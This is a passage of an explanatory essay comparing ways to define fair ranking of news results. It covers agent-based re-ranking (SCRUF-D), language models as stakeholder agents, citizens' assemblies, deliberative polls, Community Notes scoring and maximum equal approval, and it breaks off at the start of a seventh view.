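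The targets looked much easier to meet on Kiva. The recommender alone reached 66% of one agent's target and 4% of the other's. Almost every combination of rules brought both to at least 99%, and accuracy rose from 0.0074 to between 0.0080 and 0.0090. The exception was Borda with the Weighted rule, which reached 65% and 51%. But many combinations gave identical results, apparently because each list contained few loans that the agents could promote, so this test is weak evidence about which rule is best. Multi-FR was about three times as accurate as SCRUF-D here, but reached only 45% and 62% of the targets.

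A more basic limitation of these experiments is that both agents used the same kind of definition, a target share of recommendations. The experiments showed that SCRUF-D can serve two groups at once, but not that it can combine different ideas of fairness. In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness*, Aird, S̆tefancová and colleagues (2024) put several different definitions into one system and report that they combined them successfully on more than one dataset.

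### Three agents for the hospital page

The three users of the hospital page pose a harder problem, because their definitions set different targets for the same quantity. If the operator turns each criterion into an agent that works like those in the 2023 experiments, each agent's evaluation reaches 1 at its target and stays at 1 above it. The relevance agent stops acting once local outlets average 25% of the exposure, and the count agent stops at 33.3%. The equal-shares agent keeps pushing local articles toward 50%. Only the recommender's own vote counters it, and no agent acts on the relevance user's complaint that local outlets now get too much exposure.

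The operator could fix this by making each agent's evaluation drop when the local articles' share is above its target as well as when it is below. Suppose the Least Fair rule then picks the agent whose target is furthest from the average share so far, and that agent sets the page. The equal-shares agent sets it when the average is below 37.5%, and the relevance agent does when the average is above. The local articles spend roughly half the visits at ranks 1 and 2 and the rest at ranks 4 and 5, so their average share settles near 37.5%, the same share the worst-off rule gave when the operator added up dissatisfaction directly. The count agent never sets the page, because one of the other targets is always further from the average.

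Keeping all three definitions therefore still produces one long-run share, which depends on the assignment rule. The two users with the most extreme targets each see a page they consider fair about half the time, which may be easier to accept than a permanent compromise, but the count user never sees a page they consider fair. The method works best when the definitions concern different things, such as region and political range, because one article can then satisfy both.

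### Who chooses the agents and the rules

Someone must still decide which definitions become agents. Aird and colleagues say an organization should start from its mission and consult the people affected, as they did through interviews at Kiva. They accept that the software cannot make this choice, because it has no built-in definition of fairness and would run an agent designed to harm a group just as it would run one designed to help.

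They also assume that nobody will design an agent to cheat, because one organization builds all the agents and they are "on the same team". This is plausible for a nonprofit lender, but less so for a search engine whose agents represent rival outlets or campaigning users. In the earlier example, the range agent had a 44% chance of acting. If its designers made it report an evaluation of 0.2 instead of 0.8, that chance would rise to 76%.

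Even honest evaluations may not be comparable. The assignment rules treat 0.5 from one agent as worse than 0.8 from another, although the two may measure unrelated things. Aird and colleagues call comparability a somewhat strong assumption, but consider it weaker than the assumption behind the common practice of comparing fairness with revenue. Comparing how strongly different users feel poses a similar problem. An operator who set a higher target for one agent would lower its evaluations and so give it more influence, without openly assigning it more weight.

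Choosing a voting rule raises a similar difficulty. Arrow's theorem still applies when agents submit rankings, and the experiments show that different rules favor different results. Aird and colleagues found that the best rule depended on the data, though simple rescoring was often as good as anything more complex. But calling one rule better requires a single overall measure. In the film test, Ranked Pairs beats rescoring on L½, 0.737 to 0.730, while rescoring wins on the plain average of the two agents' results, 0.797 to 0.790. The choice between the two rules depends on how much inequality between the agents matters, which is itself a question about fairness.

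Users also share the burden of fairness unequally. Someone with very narrow tastes has low compatibility with every agent, so under the Lottery and Weighted rules the agents tend to act on other people's lists. Aird and colleagues call such users "bossy" and suggest that a system could require everyone to contribute a little.

For providers, the main drawback is that positions keep changing. A local paper's hospital story might appear first in the morning and fifth at noon because other local stories had done well in between. Aird and colleagues reply that fairness depends on results over time. A fixed policy misses good opportunities to help a group and forces changes when they reduce accuracy the most. In a simulation with 1,500 users who arrived in three blocks with different tastes, the three assignment rules cut the agents' accumulated shortfall by at least 90% compared with no re-ranking.

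They make an exception for results that demean people. A search engine cannot make up for racist results one day with decent results the next, so an agent representing that concern would have to act on every request.

An operator could also make the system more predictable by publishing the agents, their targets and the rules, and changing them rarely. The standard would then stay the same even though positions in the rankings moved. But an outlet could no longer judge its treatment from a single page. It would need totals over many pages, and only the operator has the logs to compute them.

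### Language models as stakeholders

Two proposals from 2026 would let language models represent the people affected. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel recommender with at least one agent each for users, providers and third parties such as local residents. The operator would learn these groups' values from surveys, interviews or design workshops and write them into each model's instructions. Each agent would rank destinations and could explain its reasons, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. An agent could be a conventional program where that works better.

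Language models can follow a plain-language description of someone's concerns, so nobody would have to turn every concern into a formula. But they have problems that SCRUF-D's agents do not. Forster and colleagues cite evidence that models negotiating with one another tend to conform, invent facts, and favor whichever agent speaks first. This is one reason the researchers prefer a vote to a discussion. They would also hide each agent's instructions from the others. However, they note that in a study by Uchoa and colleagues, mediation by a language model could favor marginalized groups, while numerical aggregation tended to maximize overall benefit. The stakeholders in that study were artificial, with preferences generated from written descriptions.

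The other proposal concerns job matching. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, give the candidate, the company and a regulator one agent each. They state that aggregation does not guarantee fairness by itself, and they add a check after the vote. If a fairness metric crosses a set threshold, the system tries other weights or another voting rule before it releases the list. This could catch bad results, but whoever sets the thresholds would be choosing a definition of fairness that can overrule the vote.

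Neither proposal has been tested with people as a complete system, and both papers leave that to future work. The closest evidence in *Fair Agents* is a study in which travelers tried a language-model trip planner designed to serve only travelers. It produced relevant suggestions, but travelers complained that it favored popular places. The study did not test whether a model can represent a hotel owner or a resident, or whether those people would accept the result of a vote cast on their behalf.

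## Fifth view: let a representative group of users deliberate and decide

Supporters of deliberation would select a group of users by lot, give them time to hear evidence and argue, and let them decide the criterion for everyone. Counting users' votes, averaging their targets and building an agent for each definition all rely on the views users already hold, but few readers of the hospital page have ever had to defend a criterion to someone who disagreed.

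### The case for talking first

People can change their minds when they hear reasons. Fauzia Bajwa, a software developer in Montreal, joined a Canadian assembly on online speech in 2020. She thought nobody should be anonymous online, because people should be accountable for what they post. Other members then explained why they had to hide their identities, some for their safety. "So I had to change my position on that," she recalls in *That Time When 42 Random Canadians Tried to Fix the Internet*, an account by two of the organizers, Johnson and MacLeod (2026).

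Something similar could happen if users discussed the six articles. The count user may not realize that an outlet can increase its share by splitting one story into two. The relevance user may not know that relevance scores learned from clicks partly reflect an article's position in the ranking. Another participant could point out these problems, whereas a survey would record only what each user already thought.

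Supporters also think a fair discussion gives the losers a reason to accept the result. A user who wanted equal shares but was outvoted has at least heard the others' reasons and had a chance to persuade them. Users who weren't chosen for the group had the same chance of being drawn as those who were. A lottery makes it hard for an outlet to pack the group with loyal readers, which it could try to do in an open vote.

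### From the lottery to the final vote

A citizens' assembly writes its own recommendations. Peter MacLeod, who chaired the Canadian assemblies, describes the method in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection of essays by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. The organizers draw members by lot and balance the group so that it resembles the population in traits such as age, gender and region. Members first learn from experts, interest groups and people the issue affects. They then discuss the options and trade-offs in small groups and as a full group, and finally draft recommendations over several rounds.

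MacLeod's assemblies aimed for consensus, by which he means that most members accept a decision as fair and legitimate even if they dislike parts of it. Members who still objected could write a minority report.

A deliberative poll, a format that James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, measures opinions instead. It usually involves 130 to 350 people, according to the philosopher Christian List's *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017). Researchers interview a random sample, send everyone a balanced briefing and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned groups, with moderators who don't steer them toward or away from agreement. They also question panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original interview questions again. They don't have to agree, so someone must still combine their answers with a voting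 rule.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

If people still disagree after talking, their votes could form a cycle. Dryzek and List (2003) argued in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* that discussion can make this less likely by promoting the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results.

List describes three steps. People identify one issue that divides them, agree on how the options line up along it, and then each pick a favorite point on that line, which makes the group's preferences single-peaked. People discussing energy, for example, might come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with cheap, dirty coal at one end, wind power at the other and natural gas in between. They can agree on this order and still prefer different options.

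The three users' majority cycle could disappear if discussion convinced them that the real question is how much exposure local outlets should get. The relevance user would then move count from last place to second, because count gives local outlets the middle share, and count would win.

But the users might settle on a different question, such as how much outlets should gain from publishing more articles. Under equal shares, a group gains nothing from an extra article. Under relevance, it gains only as far as readers find the article relevant, and under count, it gains the same amount from every article. Relevance is now the middle option, so a different user has to give way.

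| Question the group settles on | Criterion in the middle | User who changes their ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much exposure should local outlets get? | count | relevance user | count |
| How much should outlets gain by publishing more? | relevance | equal-shares user | relevance |

Each person's first choice is the same in both rows. Whoever frames the discussion can pick the winner, just as whoever set the order of the votes could in the original cycle.

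Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that this kind of agreement demands a lot and leaves little room for pluralism. The example supports them, because to agree on the first question, the relevance user must stop objecting to count's reward for quantity. List replies that a group needs less than full agreement on one line. It can avoid cycles if, for any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last.

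List has also proved a theorem about discussion, which he treats as a rule that turns people's initial rankings into their final ones. The rule must accept any initial rankings, produce consistent final ones, preserve unanimous agreement and give each person's starting view some influence. Each person's final comparison of two options must also depend only on how the group compared those two at the start. With three or more options, the only rule that meets all these conditions is one under which nobody changes their mind. List thinks the last condition is probably too strict, since learning what others think of a third option can reasonably affect how someone compares the other two. Without it, though, participants can influence others by misstating their own views.

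### What deliberative polls measured

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the idea on nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia, which covered 13 issues. For each issue they calculated

S = m/n,

where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. For the three users in the cycle, S is 2/3, the lowest possible value with three options and no ties.

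On average, S rose by 0.101 during the polls, but the change depended on how much attention the issue had already received.

| Public attention before the poll | Number of issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Low (such as electricity policy in Texas) | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (such as the goals of that policy) | 3 | +0.116 |
| High (such as the British monarchy) | 3 | −0.006 |

Participants changed their minds a good deal. In one Texas poll, among those with a clear first choice, the share who favored building wind or solar plants fell from 69% to 29% after deliberation, and the share who favored saving energy rose from 17% to 51%. But participants did not generally move closer to agreement. A measure of how far they shared the same first choice fell on nine of the 13 issues.

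Learning seems to explain part of the effect. On the issues with suitable test questions, participants' scores rose by an average of 22 percentage points. S rose by 0.147 among those who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. An experiment within the poll in New Haven, Connecticut, suggests that the discussions themselves caused the increase in S. Half of the participants discussed sharing tax revenue first and the local airport second, and the other half discussed them in the opposite order. In both groups, most or all of the increase in S on revenue sharing came around the time they discussed it.

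All 13 issues had a majority winner before the participants met, so these results do not show that discussion freed any group from a majority cycle. List notes that cycles seem to be rare even without deliberation, so the main benefit may be that people can understand the winning option as a compromise along a line they recognize. Discussion may also make group preferences inconsistent. It tended to do so in the computer simulations in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) when people were strongly biased toward their own opinions.

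Most users have probably thought little about how a news page divides exposure, and the polls found the largest changes on issues like that. Journalists and residents of the town with the hospital may have firmer views.

### Trials on platforms and the media

Meta, which owns Facebook, has run several Community Forums, starting with a pilot on climate misinformation. In December 2022, a sample of 6,488 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, according to Meta's page on that forum. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) covers a later forum, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. According to BIT, a consultancy that worked on the forums, participants in the chatbot forum wanted technology companies to keep holding such events. None of these three forums was about how to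 divide exposure between news outlets.

The Canadian assemblies came closer to that question. Between 2020 and 2022, 90 randomly selected people spent more than 6,000 hours in total on three assemblies about online harms, disinformation and the regulation of platforms. They heard from civil liberties groups as well as Facebook, Google and Twitter. According to MacLeod, the last assembly unanimously endorsed 43 recommendations. (Johnson and MacLeod credit the 43 to the first assembly.)

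Members of the three assemblies wanted platforms to disclose how their algorithms prioritize content, especially news and political discussion. They also wanted independent audits to check that ranking systems do not disproportionately amplify disinformation, hate speech or extremist content. These measures would reveal how a page treats local newspapers, but they do not set a standard for how it should treat them.

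In 2025, researchers held "citizens' parliaments" on media and democracy in Austria, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Slovenia. In each country, 20 people met for four full days. *Future roadmap for European media and democracy* (Sedlaczek, Peissl and colleagues, 2026) lists all 133 resulting resolutions, three of which concern platforms' algorithms. The Austrian participants wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms and change them to make people less likely to get stuck in "bubbles". The Irish participants asked the EU to review personalized algorithms regularly, with the aim of reducing personalization. Again, nobody proposed a rule for sharing exposure, but the organizers had asked about media in general, not about ranking.

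### Asking everyone instead

An operator could skip the lottery and let every user vote. Facebook tried this with its terms of use between 2009 and 2012. A vote bound the company only if more than 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 people took part, and nearly nine in ten opposed the proposed changes, which included ending the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result needed some 300 million participants, and the company adopted the changes.

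About 100 times as many people voted as took part in the largest Meta forum described here, but they had chosen to vote and may have differed from those who didn't. The turnout rule also meant that users who sided with the company helped it more by not voting than by voting in its favor.

Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose a much lighter process, an optional ballot each morning in which users answer one question about what they want more of in that day's feed. The platform would combine the answers by region and adjust its ranking for the next 24 hours. In their example, a banner shows the result as 30% more local news, 15% more views from across the political divide and 20% fewer viral posts. They propose putting the ballot at the top of the feed because they expect low turnout, and limiting it to verified accounts because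 they expect attempts at manipulation.

A daily ballot would be quick and visible, and users could correct a bad choice the next day. But it would measure what people feel like reading, which may differ from what they think outlets deserve, and a local paper could not plan around a rule that might change every day.

An engineer would also have to interpret the result. On the hospital page, sorting by relevance gives the local outlets 22.5% of the exposure. "30% more local news" could mean raising that share by 30%, to 29.3%. It could also mean raising each local article's relevance score by 30%, from 0.5 to 0.65, which would move the two articles up to ranks 4 and 5 and give the local outlets 24.7% of the exposure. Few voters would know that the engineer had chosen between these meanings.

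### Can so few people decide for everyone?

The majority in a small group can differ by chance from the majority of all users. Suppose 55% of all users prefer count over equal shares. In a random group of 41 users, most would prefer equal shares about a quarter of the time. In a group of 1,545, the size of Meta's chatbot forum, this would happen less than once in 10,000 draws. After the 2022 forum, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab called worldwide deliberation "entirely feasible" in *Metaverse Community Forum*, so size may not be an obstacle for a large company.

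A larger group doesn't help if certain kinds of people turn down the invitation. Organizers can correct for this only on the characteristics they choose to balance. Johnson and MacLeod say the first Canadian assembly balanced gender, age, region and language, and included Indigenous communities, but did not consider income or education.

Even a perfectly representative group stops being typical once it has spent days studying the question. In a 1999 Australian deliberative poll, support for a republic with a president appointed by parliament rose from 21% to 64% of those with a clear first choice. Australian voters then rejected it in a referendum. In 2004, a citizens' assembly of 160 people in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new voting system, which fell just short of the 60% it needed in a referendum.

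Supporters see this difference as the purpose of deliberation, because the group shows what users would think if they had time to study the question. That is a good reason to take the group's advice seriously, but a weaker reason for other users to feel bound by it, since they heard none of the arguments. MacLeod's definition of consensus covers only the members, and their acceptance of a result is little evidence of how millions of other people would react. Publishing the group's reasons and any minority reports would help, but whether that would be enough is unknown. List likewise considers it an open question whether discussion could have the same effect on a whole electorate.

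### Who asks the question, and who has to listen

Sponsors can shape the result by choosing what participants discuss. Meta says it focused its 2022 forum on closed virtual spaces so that participants could advise on products such as its own Horizon Worlds. A news feed's operator could similarly ask a group either how to support local journalism or how to show readers the most relevant stories. As the two rows of the earlier table show, the choice of question could determine which criterion the group favors.

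Organizers have some ways to limit this power. For Meta's 2022 forum, outside advisers checked the briefing materials for neutrality, according to the company's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022). In the European parliaments, the researchers set three broad topics but participants chose the subtopics. An assembly on ranking could go further by letting its members rewrite the question, or by letting local and national outlets each nominate experts.

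The sponsor can also ignore the group's answer. Meta said in advance that its forum's recommendations would be "non-binding", though it promised to publish them with a response. The Canadian government's Online Harms Act of 2024 drew on the assemblies' work but lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Bajwa says "we're just 42 people" and doubts that governments will act on such advice unless voters demand it too.

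Paris gives its assembly more power. The city has had a permanent citizens' assembly since 2021, with a role written into the council's rules. In July 2024 the council passed a bill on homelessness that the assembly had drafted, according to Claudia Chwalisz, who founded an organization that promotes such assemblies and writes in the same collection as MacLeod. A company could promise to adopt whatever criterion its users' assembly chose. But unless a law or contract prevented it, the company could withdraw that promise, as Facebook did when it ended its votes.

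### From "balanced" to a number

One of the Irish resolutions is that the media regulator should ensure "balanced representation of all groups" in public programming. On the hospital page, "balanced" could mean giving local outlets 50%, 33.3% or 25% of the exposure, so all three users could vote for it without giving anything up. A broader principle is easier for a group to agree on, but it leaves more for the engineers to decide.

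The same parliaments show that ordinary people can be more precise. The Austrians asked for their public broadcaster's regional programs to include at least eight minutes a day of local and regional reporting based on suggestions from the public. The Slovenians wanted women to make up 50% of the experts in all programming. Participants could easily picture a minute of airtime or an expert on a panel, but a share of exposure is harder to imagine. An assembly would therefore need to see how each proposed share would change actual pages, including how much less useful they would become.

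A ranking assembly would also need help from the people who run the system. In Paris, assembly members held three meetings with politicians and city officials, who told them what the city was already doing and what was feasible. Together they turned 43 ideas into 20 measures and agreed on the exact wording of the bill. Engineers could likewise test each of a ranking assembly's draft rules on past searches and report cases its members had not considered, such as a page where local outlets supply four of the six articles. Members could then decide whether they wanted a fixed share for local news or a criterion whose result varies from page to page.

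## Sixth view: seek approval of the results instead of the definition

The three users of the hospital page may never agree on a criterion, but they might still accept the same page. Suppose each user will accept any page where the local outlets' share of exposure is within 16 percentage points of that user's target. All three would then accept the page with the local articles at ranks 2 and 3. Its largest miss is 15.8 points, from the target of the user who wants equal shares. Supporters of this view would therefore show people actual results and ask whether they approve, without settling on a definition of fairness.

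Whether one page can satisfy everyone depends on how tolerant the users are. If the limit were 15 points instead of 16, no order of the six articles would suit all three users. An operator with millions of users will rarely find a page that everyone accepts, so it needs a way to choose between pages that please different people.

### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes such a rule for chatbots that answer questions on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on each side. He calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. He rejects defining a neutral chatbot as one that never changes anyone's mind, because it would have to hide good arguments.

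The same rule could apply to a page of search results. Suppose users are split evenly into two sides. The relevance side wants the most relevant articles first, and the local side wants more exposure for local outlets. The operator shows both sides two versions of the page.

| | Page P | Page Q |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the relevance side | 80% | 55% |
| Approval on the local side | 40% | 55% |
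| Approval among all users | 60% | 55% |
| Approval on the less satisfied side | 40% | 55% |
| Gap between the sides | 40 points | 0 points |

P wins on a total count because more users approve of it. Q wins under the worst-off rule, which depends only on approval from the less satisfied side, and under Stray's rule. If the relevance side made up 70% of users, P's total would rise to 68%, but Q would still win under the other two rules because they don't depend on the size of each side.

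Equal approval is not enough, since a page that everybody hates has it too. If a page R won 70% approval on the relevance side and 60% on the local side, both sides would like it better than Q. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a first step, which discards any result if another does better on one side and at least as well on the other. The remaining results form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the rule picks the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. From P, Q and R, it discards Q and picks R.

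Stray's rule and the worst-off rule lead to the same choice if small edits can shift approval gradually, because some result on the frontier then has equal approval from both sides, and any other result on the frontier is worse for one of them. Such gradual shifts are plausible for a written answer, which an author can change one phrase at a time. The rules can disagree on a news page, because six articles have only 720 possible orders. Suppose one page won 52% approval on the relevance side and 50% on the local side, while another won 51% and 90%. The worst-off rule would pick the second page, because its lower approval is 51% rather than 50%. Stray's rule would pick the first because it has the smaller gap, giving up 40 points of approval on the local side to gain one point on the relevance side. Stray and colleagues allow other measures of balance, including the worst-off rule, and found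 that the choice of measure made little difference in their data.

Those data came from 7,434 people in the United States, who judged AI-written answers on 20 disputed political issues. Each of 200 questions based on Reddit posts had eight answers. Five were the default answers of different AI models, two each argued for one side, and one was a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. Participants stated their position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing its source. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

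| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer had the highest average across the two sides, the highest score on the less satisfied side and almost no gap between the sides, so all three rules would choose it on these averages. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 on both sides, which is mild approval on a scale where "neutral" counted as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75. Approval was harder to win on abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. Some people objected to balance itself, including a participant who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

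A news page is a harder case than a written answer because an answer can give each side its own paragraph, but only one article can come first on a page. The participants also judged how an answer treated their political views, whereas the users of the hospital page disagree about what outlets deserve.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Some systems already select individual items by whether people on different sides of a divide approve of them. The best-documented is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to all users only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have started similar programs, and Meta's *Community Notes* page describes the same condition.

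Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, set out the model behind X's system. It treats the rating that person *i* gives note *j* as a sum:

rᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢδⱼ + error.

- μ is a baseline, the general level of all ratings.
- αᵢ is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate generously.
- βⱼ is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else.
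- γᵢδⱼ is the viewpoint term. It multiplies the rater's position on a scale by the note's position, so it is positive if they lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions.

Software sets positions on the scale by looking for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without anyone labeling people as left or right. People who like the same notes end up close together.

A note's score is its note term alone. The baseline is the same for every note, and the rater term describes the rater. The viewpoint term captures the support a note gets because it suits one side, which the designers want to discount.

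Suppose 25 equally generous people rate two notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. Twenty lean left (position −1) and five lean right (position +1). The baseline is 0.3.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share of all ratings | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Note B | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.5 |

For note A, the model attributes the split to viewpoint, which adds 0.5 to each rating from the left and subtracts 0.5 from each rating from the right. That leaves 0.2 for the note itself. Note B has no such split and keeps the full 0.5. X's guide to the algorithm generally sets the threshold for "Helpful" status at 0.40, so B would pass and A would fail despite having just as many helpful ratings. (The real model also pulls its estimates toward zero, which makes it harder for a note with few ratings to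 pass.)

In this simple case, the note term equals the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the baseline. It corrects for one side supplying more of the raters, but it does not require equal approval. Pages P and Q would score 0.30 and 0.25, both below the threshold. This method would put P first, while Stray's rule would put Q first.

Most Community Notes on X don't get enough approval to be displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, which left 7.0% on display. Among languages with more than 1,000 notes, the share displayed ranged from 5.8% in Polish to 24.3% in Serbian, according to *Community Notes* (2025). *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the overall share has broadly declined since May 2024.

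*Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the ratings on notes written in 2026 to flag misleading posts were "Helpful". One difficulty is that notes get too few ratings. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Goyal and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, match the estimated quality of notes more closely. In their tests on widely rated notes, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy.

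### Evidence from social media feeds

X can leave a post without a note, but a feed has to fill every position. The largest field test of alternative feeds is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which researchers submitted ideas for ranking systems that might reduce hostility between political groups. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five new rankings or to a control group with the usual feed. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

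The main measure of polarization combined how warmly people felt toward each party's voters and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own side and toward the other side narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

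| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in polarization (standard deviations) | Change in time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36 |
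| Diverse Approval | replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.51 |
| Add News | added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | +0.19 |

Only the changes of −0.042 and −0.044 in polarization were statistically significant on their own. (The paper's headline figure for time on X, an extra 0.32 minutes a day across all five rankings, matches its figure for the two Uprank rankings alone. The five changes in the table average 0.13.)

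The Diverse Approval ranking tests this section's idea. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each candidate post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 from both. The system then favored qualifying posts with a higher score from the less enthusiastic party, which is a version of the worst-off rule.

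The ranking's effect on polarization was too small to distinguish from zero, but the estimate is imprecise. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 0.046 to an increase of 0.024, so the ranking may have worked as well as the best of the others or not at all. Users' reports of their experiences barely changed, but users spent about a sixth less time on X.

This study is a limited test of seeking approval. The researchers did not systematically check the language model's scores against real people's opinions, so the feed relied on guesses about what each party would like. They also measured hostility between parties, not whether users or outlets considered the ranking fair. The extension worked only on desktop computers. Changing everyone's feed might have larger effects if it led people to write different posts.

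### Who counts as a side

Someone has to define the sides before measuring approval on each. If the operator of the hospital page divided users into left and right, 55% of each side could approve of a page that every resident of the town with the hospital rejected, because the residents are a small part of each side.

Stray, Yang and colleagues chose the sides in their study by picking one survey question for each issue. They acknowledge that people may dispute which positions should count, and suggest using data to choose them. A method called proportionally representative clustering looks for a chosen number of positions that best represent a population. With *k* positions, it guarantees fair representation to any group with similar views that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. This works for large groups, but if the town's residents were 2% of users, the guarantee would cover them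 only if there were at least 50 positions, and a page could hardly win equal approval from 50 sides.

Community Notes learns from ratings how its users are divided, but it places them on one scale. Goyal and colleagues defend this by noting that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that most people rate too few notes for software to place them reliably on several scales. Ordinary people's views fit one scale less well. In the study of AI answers, opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide. A preference for local news might also be almost unrelated to it.

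Equal approval also gives a small side as much influence as a large one. Stray, Yang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because minorities often have less power. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups alike can preserve the existing imbalance. The researchers reply that people often dispute which side has more power, and that favoring one would drive the other away from a shared source of information.

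A side can also gain by hiding what it would accept. If enough people on the relevance side pretended to dislike page Q that its approval there fell from 55% to 10%, both Stray's rule and the worst-off rule would switch to P. Community Notes has a related weakness. Its model places new raters near the middle of the scale until it has more data, so newly recruited partisans can look neutral.

### Popular, accurate or fair

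People on both sides can approve of something false or fail to approve of something true. The political scientist Andrew Hall acknowledges in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as not neutral. ISD, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, found in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) that accurate, well-sourced notes about charged political events often went unpublished.

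Stray, Yang and colleagues hypothesize that equal approval will encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. Their study covered disputes about values, not facts. Goyal and colleagues cite research that gives the hypothesis some support. It found that politically balanced groups of ordinary people can identify misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. An operator could also remove inaccurate articles first and seek approval only for the order of the rest, but someone would then have to judge accuracy.

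Approval may not measure fairness to outlets either, since readers on both sides could be content with a page that ranks local outlets far down. The operator could instead ask readers whether a page treats outlets fairly, but they might not separate that from whether they like the page. In the study of AI answers, ratings of approval, bias and fairness were all strongly correlated.

Readers can also easily overlook small losses. Sorting the hospital page by relevance alone gives the local outlets 22.5% of the exposure, which is below even the 25% that the relevance criterion requires. Few readers would reject a page over a gap of 2.5 points. But if this happened on every page, local outlets would lose a tenth of the exposure they were due under that criterion, and no survey about single pages would reveal it.

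### When nothing wins approval on both sides

A high threshold for approval leaves gaps where people disagree most. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 midterm elections. Lowering the threshold would display more notes, but ISD warns of a "paradox of consensus": people may trust the program partly because it avoids the most divisive disputes. A news feed using the same approach might favor inoffensive stories over an investigation that angers one party.

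Maximum equal approval has no threshold, so it always produces a choice, though that choice may be unpopular. If the best result on a divided topic gets 30% approval from each side, the rule has treated the sides equally, but 70% of each side did not approve. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more broadly that true neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable.

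Asking users whether they approve of the results avoids several problems with agreeing on a definition. Users don't have to understand exposure formulas or defend a principle, and nobody has to translate a word like "balanced" into a number. Approval rates, like total scores, cannot form a majority cycle.

But the operator still has to choose the sides, the question and the pages to test, and any of these can change the winner. It also cannot survey people about millions of pages, so software would have to predict approval, as GPT-4o-mini did in the field experiment. Those predictions would become the working standard, and outlets would find them hard to plan around. When even the best shared page has little support, an operator might stop looking for one. Stray himself has helped build MySky, a feed that lets users adjust their own ranking, introduced in *Meet the algorithm you can actually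 control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026).

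## Seventh view: let each user choose a definition

Supporters of this view would let each user pick a definition of fairness, much as users already pick a language, so that nobody has to decide for everyone. A search engine builds each results page on request, so it could put the local articles at ranks 4 and 5 for the relevance user and at ranks 1 and 2 for the equal-shares user.

### The case for personal settings

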